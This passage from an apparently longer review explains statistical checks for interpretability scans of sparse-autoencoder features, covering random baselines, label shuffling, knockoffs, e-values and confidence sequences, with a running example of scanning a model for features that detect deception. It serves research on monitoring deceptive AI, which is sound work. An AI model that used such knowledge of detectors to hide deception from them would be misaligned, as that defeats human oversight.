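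The third test used a regression on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the gap reached about 25 standard deviations by the end of the model, so a real effect can pass this harder comparison.

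*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A search for a single deception feature would fail this way if the model spread deception over hundreds of features.
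- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for instance by treating a probe's success as evidence that the model computes the concept.

The random BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch between measurement and claim. Multiple testing correction addresses only part of the first.

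### Five comparisons

The available comparisons differ in what they hold fixed, and so in which explanations they can rule out.

| Comparison | What the researcher does | What a passing score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the "deceptive" and "honest" labels at random | Luck in which transcripts carry which label |
| Random directions | Tests directions drawn at random, with the same length | Any direction would have done as well |
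| Rotated activations | Applies one random rotation to all the activations | Any set of axes would have done as well as the neurons |
| Randomised network | Repeats the scan on the same architecture with random weights | The text and the architecture are enough to produce the score |
| Matched controls | Tests components with similar activity and no supposed link | Any component this active would have done as well |

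Shuffling labels is the closest match to the null hypothesis behind an ordinary scan. It leaves the activations unchanged, so it preserves how often each feature is active and how features are correlated. But shuffled scores are easy to exceed. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how different networks arrange words by similarity, and even an untrained network's agreement with the others exceeded every shuffled score and survived Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A restricted shuffle can at least rule out a known confound. In that study, the researchers swapped labels only between words of the same length, so word length could not explain the agreement.

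A shuffle test must also repeat every step that used the labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) describes a direction in activation space, built using role labels, that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. When the researchers kept the direction fixed and shuffled the labels, the evidence for the ordering was strong. When they rebuilt the direction after each shuffle, the evidence was weaker, because a direction built from meaningless labels also fits those labels to some extent. Likewise, a researcher who uses the real labels to choose the most promising layer has to choose again with the shuffled labels each time.

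Random directions are most useful in steering experiments, where a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features together in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, and the model filled recipes and repair instructions with placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions. Random directions that distorted the activations equally produced placeholder text in only 6 of 2,400 completions, though they reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third. Results also depend on the strength of the push. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), random directions scored 13.4% on a causal test at the strength chosen in advance, and all 15 dictionaries beat them. At higher strengths, random directions reached 48%.

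Rotating the activations preserves every distance and angle between them, so a probe that can combine all the neurons works just as well afterwards. Rotation therefore can't test whether a concept is present, but it can test a claim about one neuron. If that neuron separates deceptive from honest transcripts better than the best axis from nearly all random rotations, the concept aligns with the model's neurons.

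Comparison with a randomised network is the most direct test of what training contributed, but it is awkward for a dictionary scan. Each random network needs its own dictionary, and feature 512 in one dictionary has no counterpart in another. The researcher can compare the highest scores or the number of hits, but can't tell which features' scores are due to training. Comparison with a partly trained network, or one with its original embeddings and random layers, narrows down where the score comes from.

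Matched controls account for differences in how often features are active, since a feature that is active on half of all tokens has more chances to affect the output than a rare one. They matter most in ablation experiments. The researcher needs many of them, because a hit that is no different from its controls would still score higher than a single control half the time.

### How many shuffles a scan needs

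Suppose the researcher shuffles the labels B times, and r of the shuffled scores are at least as high as a feature's real score. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. If the feature is unlinked, its real score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so the p-value is valid for any number of shuffles. Without the added ones, a feature whose real score beat every shuffled score would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

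With B shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. Either is low enough for a single test at the 0.05 level. But in a scan of 32,768 features, a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 requires a p-value of 0.05/32,768 or less, so each feature needs at least 655,359 shuffles before it can pass.

Benjamini–Hochberg has a similar problem. With 999 shuffles the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and at q = 0.10 features with that p-value pass only if there are at least 328 of them. If all 100 linked features beat every shuffle, and about 33 unlinked ones did so by luck, the total would be about 133 and the scan would return nothing.

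Running 655,000 label shuffles is feasible when the score is a difference in averages, because each shuffle only regroups the same 1,000 numbers for each feature. The whole job takes about 2 × 10¹³ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can finish within minutes. But training dictionaries on 655,000 random networks would be infeasible.

The researcher can also pool scores, comparing each feature with the shuffled scores of all features. A hundred shuffles then give about 3.3 million scores, so the lowest possible p-value is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Pooling assumes that all unlinked features have the same distribution of scores, which is doubtful when some are active in nearly every transcript and others in only a few. If a feature is active in only five of the 1,000 transcripts, the strongest possible result is that all five are deceptive, and shuffling produces that result about 3% of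 the time. More shuffles can't lower the feature's true p-value below about 0.03, but pooling can make it look smaller.

By the same arithmetic, a feature must be active in at least 20 transcripts to pass the Bonferroni threshold here. Features for specialised hazardous knowledge could easily appear in fewer unless the researcher collects texts about the subject.

### Comparing with the highest score

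In 1993, Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described a method that needs far fewer shuffles. After each shuffle, the researcher scores every feature and records only the highest score. A feature's corrected p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and r is the number whose highest score equals or exceeds the feature's real score. A thousand shuffles are enough, because each recorded score is the highest of 32,768 feature scores. The method controls the family-wise error rate. Carlson's search of survey answers used the same principle, with random reweighting instead of shuffling.

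The method gains power when features are correlated, because a group of near-copies is little more likely to produce a high score by chance than a single feature is. Suppose the highest scores from 32,768 correlated features behaved like those from 1,000 independent ones. The effective cutoff would then be 0.05/1,000, and a scan with 100 linked features at a d of 0.18 would find about ten of them, compared with two under Bonferroni. When some features are truly linked, the guarantee holds only if their links do not change how the unlinked features' scores vary together.

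Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied the idea to SAE features. They shuffled completions between groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in average activation across all features. They used raw differences because noise inflated the standardised ones. With raw differences, however, features with large activations tend to set the maximum, so a feature with small activations could separate the two groups perfectly and still fail the test.

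### Using the scan as its own comparison

In 2004 the statistician Bradley Efron proposed estimating the null distribution from the scan itself. The researcher first converts each feature's score to a z-score. If the test's assumptions hold, the z-scores of unlinked features should have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a scan for a rare concept, nearly all features are unlinked, so the middle of the z-score histogram shows how unlinked features actually behave. The researcher fits a bell curve, called the empirical null, to that middle and calculates p-values from the curve.

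Bonferroni's cutoff for 32,768 features is a z-score of about 4.8. If the z-scores of features unlinked to the concept have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, about 44 of these features will pass the cutoff, instead of the expected 0.05. Dividing every z-score by 1.5 restores the intended error rate. The extra spread might come from related transcripts or from a confound that shifts thousands of features slightly, but the researcher can make this correction without knowing which.

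However, a curve that fits the middle may fit badly in the tails, where the hits are, especially when many features are rarely active. The empirical null would also treat real effects as background if deception changed thousands of features a little. It does not remove a confound that strongly affects a few hundred features, like the 500 formatting features in the earlier example, because their scores lie far from the middle.

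### Why tokens are not independent observations

Tokens from the same transcript resemble each other, so a test that counts each one separately exaggerates the evidence. If activations on two tokens from the same transcript have a correlation of ρ, and each transcript has n tokens, the effective number of observations is

total tokens / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts with 400 tokens each, if ρ is 0.1, the 400,000 tokens carry only as much information as about 9,800 independent ones. A test that treats them all as independent produces z-scores about 6.4 times too spread out, and about 76% of unlinked features pass a p-value cutoff of 0.05. Even with ρ = 0.01, 38% pass. Longer transcripts barely help, because at ρ = 0.1 a transcript of any length carries no more information than ten independent tokens.

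Bennett and colleagues similarly noted that brain scan measurements taken close together in time resemble each other, and that multiple testing correction doesn't account for this. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens doesn't either, because it breaks up the transcripts and again wrongly treats their tokens as independent. The researcher should reduce each transcript to one number, or shuffle labels between whole transcripts.

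Transcripts may also come in groups. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 4,000 completions from Qwen3-1.7B using only 40 prompts, and shuffled the completions individually. Completions of the same prompt, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe, have a lot in common, so shuffling them individually probably made chance differences look smaller than they are.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) tests whether a model's activations reflect how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, using four labels in each scenario. The researchers shuffled the labels by scenario, drawing one rearrangement of the four labels for each scenario and applying it to all the items in that scenario. For tests that involved choosing classifier settings, they repeated the choice inside each of the 1,000 shuffles.

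Keeping groups intact when shuffling labels can show how little evidence there is. If 1,000 transcripts come from only ten scenarios, five deceptive and five honest, there are 252 ways to assign the labels to scenarios. The p-value can't be below about 0.004, however many transcripts the researcher generates from those scenarios.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat random baselines?

Two studies have applied random comparisons to SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores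 fell close to chance only in a control that gave a token new random numbers every time it appeared.

Features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference. A feature that responds only to the word "bomb" could therefore get a high score in a network that has learned nothing about weapons.

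The scores don't always overlap. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra.

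Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. Their main results compare random baselines with fully trained SAEs on three measures:

- **Interpretability:** how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to predict which passages activate it. The baseline scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAE.
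- **Probing:** how accurately the single best feature identifies a property such as a text's language or sentiment, where guessing would score 0.50. The baseline scored 0.69, against 0.72.
- **Editing:** how well changing features alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving related facts alone. The baseline scored 0.73, against 0.72.

These figures do not all come from the same baseline. The averages over three runs, for one SAE design with 73,728 features on the open model Gemma 2 2B, show the differences:

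| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baseline that matches the trained SAE on editing is only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that directions this constrained have almost no chance of closely matching an arbitrary concept. These directions can still learn a lot, though, since each can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with some other useful direction, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With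 directions fixed completely, the editing score drops to 0.55.

The probing result is more worrying for scans because probing, like a scan, picks the best feature from a huge dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of features, some will inevitably align with a concept. Multiple testing correction would not remove such a hit if the feature's direction really separated the texts. The hit would show that the model's activations contain information about the concept, but not that the SAE had found a unit the model uses.

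Small gaps between scores are hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues found that trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each test used only three training runs, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much scores vary across repeated evaluations of the same SAE. Two scores from single evaluations must be about 0.016 apart on interpretability, or 0.035 apart on probing, to differ reliably. By that standard, the interpretability gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, but a probing gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise if the scores came from single evaluations.

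Chanin also found that a version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of five can detect differences as small as 0.004. Random dictionaries might do worse on this more precise test. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. They suggest requiring new designs to clearly beat the baselines.

Flaws in the benchmarks are less likely to explain the results of their experiment with artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. Each design explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which suggests SAEs may miss rare dangerous concepts.

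*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the proposed improvements to interpretability methods, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its response to the broader objection that better methods, rather than more statistics, will solve these problems. The paper exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them. Much of Anthropic's search of Claude 3 Sonnet could qualify as exploratory, but a claim that a particular feature detects deception would not.

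### When several explanations fit equally well

Even a perfect comparison may leave more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. A tiny network has an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher switches off either node, the output is still correct, so the other node alone seems to explain the behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

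A different experiment shows that both nodes belong in the explanation. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation using only B cannot predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation using only A in the same way. In a large model, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Until they do, they should report that either pathway is sufficient rather than pick one.

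Dictionaries have the same ambiguity. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, notes that infinitely many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well with equally few active features. The researchers trained three SAEs on each network from different random starts and paired their features as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity within pairs was only about 0.35.

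The similarity between two SAEs' features also needs a baseline, because matching two sets of random directions gives a similarity above zero. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares agreement between SAEs with agreement between random dictionaries. In its experiments, SAEs with limited training could appear to have finished learning to reconstruct activations while the similarity between their features was still within 1.5% of the random level. A scan of such an SAE could control its false discovery rate and still return features that exist only because of the random seed.

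## Can the error rate be guaranteed when components are correlated or testing stops early?

Even when every feature has a sound p-value, the error rate among the features a researcher selects depends on how the features are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule can exceed its target error rate when features are correlated. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version keeps the error rate within the target even then, but has much less power. Both rules also assume that the amount of data did not depend on the results, but in practice people often run some tests, look at the results, and continue if they seem promising.

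Two newer tools deal with these problems. Knockoffs build the correlations between features into the comparison. E-values are a measure of evidence that replaces p-values and works under any correlation, and some forms also let the researcher stop testing at any time.

### How knockoffs work

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the label. If a feature predicts deception no better than its knockoff, the researcher has no reason to report it.

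The original method, from 2015, applied only to linear models with at least as many observations as features. According to *SelectPFN* (2026), a 2018 version called Model-X knockoffs makes no assumption about how the features relate to the label, but the researcher must know how the features themselves are distributed. That seems a good tradeoff for a scan, because researchers don't know how a model's features relate to deception but can run the model on a large amount of text and record how the features behave.

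The copies must meet two conditions. The first, the swap condition, is that no statistical test can detect when all of a feature's activations are exchanged with those of its copy, provided the labels are hidden. This must also hold for any group of features exchanged together. The second condition is that the copies tell us nothing about the label beyond what the real features tell us. The researcher meets it by making the copies without looking at the labels.

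If the activations follow a joint bell curve, copies with the right averages, variances and correlations satisfy the swap condition. The Gaussian construction has three steps:

1. Subtract each feature's average and estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together.
2. Choose a number s, which sets how far the copies may differ from the originals, and form the matrix S with s along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
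3. For each transcript with activations x, calculate the copies as

x̃ = x(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise

Here I is the identity matrix, and the noise is drawn from a normal distribution with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. The first term keeps enough of the real activations to preserve the correlations, and the noise restores the variance. When every feature has a variance of 1, each has a correlation of 1 − s with its copy. If the features are also uncorrelated, s can be 1, which makes the copies pure noise.

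The researcher then fits a single model that predicts the label from the real features and the copies together. A common choice is logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Each feature gets the statistic

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

If a feature is unlinked, exchanging it with its copy makes no difference, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore indicates how many unlinked features have W at or above t. The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest t for which

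(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports every feature with W at or above that threshold. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below q for any number of transcripts and any pattern of correlation, provided that the copies satisfy both conditions. It needs no p-values. The rule also works with other measures of importance, as long as exchanging a feature with its copy reverses the sign of W. A poor measure costs power but does not break the guarantee.

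### Knockoffs for sentiment features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar applied this procedure to a dictionary of 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, because estimating the covariance stably requires more sentences than features. At q = 0.10 the threshold was W = 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or below, because a twelfth would have raised the estimated false share to 13/129, just over 10%.

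Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because a test with too little power can miss features that do carry information. The study's figures suggest that this happened. If the knockoffs were valid, features unrelated to sentiment would have positive and negative values of W in roughly equal numbers. But 332 of the 512 values were positive, so at most 180 were negative, which implies at most roughly 360 unrelated features and at least 150 related ones. If 10% of the 129 hits were false, about 116 were real, so the procedure probably missed 30 or more related features.

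The study also suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the 10% limit applies to the average across repeats of the study, as it does for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false. Here the repeats would use new random copies as well as new sentences, and Enkhbayar drew the copies only once.

The procedure selected features for their high W, so their average W would be higher than that of the rest even if there were no signal. Cutting off the top quarter of a pure bell curve gives an effect size d of about 2.7 by the same formula. The study treats its d of 1.79 as evidence that the method separates signal from noise, but selection alone could produce a gap that large.

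About half of all unlinked features should have negative W, and the method uses these values to estimate the number of false hits. The study also describes the five features with the most negative W, down to −0.445, as misleading patterns that correlate with sentiment in this dataset, but negative values don't need that explanation.

### When the copies are not convincing

The guarantee depends on the swap condition, which Gaussian copies of SAE features do not satisfy. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most text and never negative, while its Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so the two are easy to tell apart. Enkhbayar writes that the approach does not assume normality, but the experiment relies on a Gaussian approximation.

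This mismatch could produce false hits. Suppose a film review is more likely to be negative when feature A is very active, and feature B is active only when A is very active. Once A is known, B adds no information about whether the review is negative. But a logistic regression models A's effect as a straight line, and B can improve the fit by correcting that line where A is high. B's Gaussian copy preserves its correlation with A but not this pattern, so it can't make the same correction. B then gets a positive W and may become a hit.

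*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) measures the effect of using the wrong distribution. It compares the probability that a feature and its copy have the values a and b with the probability that they have the values b and a. If the copies are right, the two probabilities are equal. But if a feature is at 0 and its Gaussian copy is at −0.3, the reversed case is impossible because the feature can't be −0.3, so this measure can't give a useful limit on the error rate. The real error rate might still be close to 10%. A researcher could check this by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few chosen features, and counting how many other features the procedure selects.

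A researcher can make better copies with the deep knockoffs described in *SelectPFN*, which do not require the features to follow a bell curve. The researcher can also learn the features' distribution from far more text than the labelled transcripts. According to *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018), knockoffs remain valid when a study samples people with and without a disease separately, and even when the researcher builds the copies using only healthy people. By the same argument, someone scanning for deception could use a balanced set of honest and deceptive transcripts, even though deception is rare in practice, and could learn the features' distribution from a large collection of honest text.

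### Features that hide each other

Knockoffs also test a different null hypothesis from the scans in earlier sections, which counted a feature as linked if it behaved differently in deceptive and honest transcripts. With knockoffs, a feature counts as linked only if it adds information about the label that the other tested features do not provide.

The stricter definition can remove redundant hits. If the deceptive transcripts are longer and one feature measures length precisely, features that track only length, and do so less precisely, should drop out. But the definition can also hide important features. Suppose two features are identical and both become active whenever the model deceives someone. Neither adds information to the other, so both null hypotheses are true, and a perfect knockoff procedure would report neither. Carlson's scan of survey answers had the opposite problem, counting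 several overlapping features about articles as separate hits.

Near-duplicates reduce power throughout the scan when the construction uses one value of s for all features, as Enkhbayar's does. That value cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which approaches zero when some combination of features barely varies. If all features have variance 1 and one pair has correlation 0.99, s can be at most 0.02. Every feature then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own copy, which makes the two hard for the model to distinguish. Enkhbayar suggests testing groups of features first, then individual features within the groups that pass. Reporting a group as linked to deception would also avoid having to choose between duplicates.

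Choosing the 512 most active features is legitimate because the choice does not use the labels. But it leaves out 98% of the dictionary, including rarely active features, and features for hazardous knowledge are likely to be among those.

### E-values as bets

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. It can be thought of as the amount a researcher ends up with after starting with £1 and betting against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. On average, the researcher can't make money unless the null hypothesis is false, so a large e-value is evidence against it.

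Suppose a researcher removes a candidate feature and a matched control separately on the same prompt, and notes which removal does more damage. The researcher starts with £1 and bets 40% of the current money on the candidate for each prompt, so a win multiplies the money by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. Under the null hypothesis, the candidate does more damage half the time, so the average multiplier is 1, as required. If the candidate does more damage on 15 of 20 prompts, the money grows to 1.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁵, or about £12.

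An e-value of 20 is about as strong as a p-value of 0.05 in the sense that an unlinked feature can reach it at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, the feature's average e-value would exceed one. In general, 1/e is a valid p-value, though usually a conservative one. Converting a p-value to an e-value loses strength. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives e = 1/√p − 1 as one option, which turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of only 99.

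Wang and Ramdas recommend e-values when the assumptions behind a p-value are doubtful. They note that geneticists often see p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰ from samples that could hardly support them, which often indicates a wrong model. A p-value depends on the whole distribution of scores under the null hypothesis, including the extreme tail, whereas an e-value requires only a limit on an average. E-values are also easy to combine. The average of several e-values for the same feature is always an e-value, and so is their product if each new one has an expected value of at most one given the earlier results. P-values usually have more power when their assumptions hold.

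### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas proposed e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule that uses e-values to control the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least m/(k × q), and reports the top k features. This is the same as applying Benjamini–Hochberg to 1/e, but e-BH controls that rate under any dependence between features, with no correction.

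If the rule reports k hits, each unlinked feature among them adds 1/k to the false share. To be on the list, a feature's e-value e must be at least m/(k × q), so 1/k is at most q × e/m. An unlinked feature that is not on the list adds nothing, so the same bound holds for it. Since e averages at most one, the average addition is at most q/m. Adding this up over the m₀ unlinked features gives a false discovery rate of at most q × m₀/m, the bound in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022). The argument for Benjamini–Hochberg needed independence because it held the other p-values fixed while one varied, but here the bound on each feature's addition holds whatever the other e-values are.

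The thresholds are high, however. In the scan of 32,768 features at q = 0.10, reporting 55 hits requires each to have an e-value of at least 5,958. A researcher converting p-values as above would need each to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is stricter than Bonferroni. E-BH is therefore most useful when the researcher can calculate e-values directly from the experiment.

E-values also help with the randomness of knockoffs, since a feature may pass with one set of copies and fail with another. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the e-BH proof only requires the expected e-values of the unlinked features to add up to no more than m. Knockoffs can supply e-values that meet this looser requirement. In each run, a selected feature gets m/(1 + k), where k is the number of features at or below −t, and every other feature gets zero. The researcher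 averages the results over many runs and applies e-BH. In Enkhbayar's run, each of the 129 hits would get an e-value of at least 43, just above the 40 that e-BH requires for a list of that length. A feature that passed in only half of such runs would average about 21 and drop out.

*Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) uses this approach to find the terms of physics equations. It reports that when the knockoff runs and e-BH use the same q, a stricter q can add hits that a looser one left out, because tightening q raises the e-values of the features that survive. Fixing the level for the knockoff runs in advance prevents this.

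### Stopping when the results look good

Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly during a test can raise the false positive rate. Suppose a researcher plans to use 1,000 prompts, checks a feature after every 100, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. A feature with no link to the concept then passes about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

A bet that runs prompt by prompt does not have this problem. The running total is called an e-process, which means that its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one, even if the researcher decides when to stop based on the results. The probability that an unlinked feature's total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher with £12 after 20 prompts can therefore keep testing. At the same success rate, the total would reach about £146 after 40 prompts.

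*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that a bet that is valid on its own can fail when the decision to stop depends on other bets running alongside it. This is because the results for one feature may reveal what is about to happen to another. The guarantee holds if new results depend on past results only through conditions that the researcher can see and has accounted for. Ablation tests on independently drawn prompts meet this requirement, but ten prompts adapted from the same story might not, since one feature's results on the first few could predict another's results on the rest. If the requirement is met, the researcher may even stop when the list reaches a chosen length.

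More data can also remove a hit. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, illustrate this with two hypotheses, here one per feature. At q = 0.05, e-BH reports one feature if its e-value is at least 40, or both if each is at least 20. Suppose the e-values are 30 and 10, then 12 and 30 after more prompts. Neither feature passes at either point. Both would have passed if the researcher had stopped testing the first feature at 30 and continued only with the second.

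A single feature's highest total so far is safe to use, because the 5% limit covers it too, but e-BH loses its guarantee when it uses the highest totals of dependent features. Tavyrikov and colleagues built a case with two true null hypotheses in which the false discovery rate was about 1.08 times the target. In a more ordinary simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses, the rate stayed below the target. A safe alternative is to shrink each highest total before applying e-BH, for example by taking its square root and subtracting one. More data then never removes a hit, but the shrinking considerably reduces power.

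### Six features in GPT-2

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) combined e-processes with e-BH to test whether SAE features are causally necessary for a task. Each feature's e-process came from paired ablation experiments on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

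The procedure returned six of 89 candidate features at a target error rate of 0.05. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. That is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if many of the other 83 also had fitting interpretations. On an artificial task with known answers, Khera found no false hits in any of ten runs. This satisfies the 5% limit, but it may also mean the procedure is stricter than it needs to be.

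For six features to pass, each must have an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. In the earlier betting example, where the candidate does more damage on three prompts in four, this takes about 46 prompts. The numbers for other scans at the same 0.05 target are:

| Candidates | Hits | e-value each hit needs | Approximate prompts per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1 | 1,780 | 60 |
| 89 | 6 | 297 | 46 |
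| 89 | 20 | 89 | 36 |
| 32,768 | 1 | 655,360 | 107 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 109,227 | 93 |
| 32,768 | 20 | 32,768 | 83 |

Testing a full dictionary of 32,768 features instead of 89 only doubles the prompts needed for each feature, because a successful bet grows exponentially. The total number of candidate ablations needed for six hits would rise much more, from about 4,100 to about three million, if every feature received the same number of prompts.

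Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit found none of the 89 features on the same data. If Khera used the knockoff+ rule, its minimum number of hits could explain the whole difference, so the result does not show that ablation tests are more sensitive. The numerator in the knockoff+ formula is at least 1, so at a target of q the rule selects either at least 1/q features or none. At a target of 0.05, the minimum is 20. If only six features stood out, the rule would select none, even with perfect copies and six very large values of W. Relaxing the target to 0.10 would lower the minimum only to ten.

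The poor fit of Gaussian copies to sparse activations could also have contributed. The two methods also look for different things, since knockoffs detect features that help predict a label, while ablation detects features whose removal changes the output. A comparison on artificial data with at least 20 truly linked features could separate these explanations.

### Putting limits on the size of an effect

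An e-process can test whether an effect is zero. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate how large an effect is, and lets the researcher check the results at any time. The researcher first defines a score between 0 and 1, the inputs the claim covers, and the interventions to perform on the model. The method then estimates the average score over those inputs and interventions.

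An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as the whole interval is above 0.90 and report that the average is at least 0.90.

Asiaee compares two ways to build the sequence. The simpler one uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a fixed sample of n tests and an error probability δ, the margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on each side. To allow repeated checks, Asiaee divides the 5% error probability among all possible sample sizes, so the interval after n tests uses 0.05 × 6/(π²n²). With 2,000 tests, the margin is about 0.030 for a fixed sample and about 0.070 when repeated checks are allowed.

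The second way is to run a separate bet against every possible value of the average. For a candidate value v, each new score y multiplies the money by 1 + λ(y − v), where the researcher sets the stake λ using only earlier scores. If v is the true average, the expected multiplier is 1, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval contains every value for which the money has stayed below 20. When the scores vary little, the money bet against wrong values grows quickly, so the interval shrinks sooner. Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of tests, so consistent scores don't narrow it.

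The main experiment again used GPT-2 small and sentences about Mary and John. Asiaee evaluated circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. He ran the model on a corrupted sentence, copied in the heads' activations from the intact one, and measured how much of the model's original preference for the right name returned. All the circuits restored about 96% to 97% of that preference. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.070 with Hoeffding's method and 0.005 with betting. Certifying that the 13-head circuit restored at least 90% took 1,875 tests with Hoeffding's method and 102 with betting.

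In the experiments, betting reduced the amount of testing needed for certification by a factor of roughly 10 to 30. The reduction was largest when the scores were consistent and close to 1. It may be smaller for a single SAE feature, which may have a much weaker and more variable effect. Asiaee also tested the confidence sequences in 500 runs per setting, some with repeated checks. The Hoeffding sequences always contained the true value. The betting sequences contained it in 93% to 100% of runs, which Asiaee describes as at or above the intended rate, though 93% would be slightly low for a 95% sequence.

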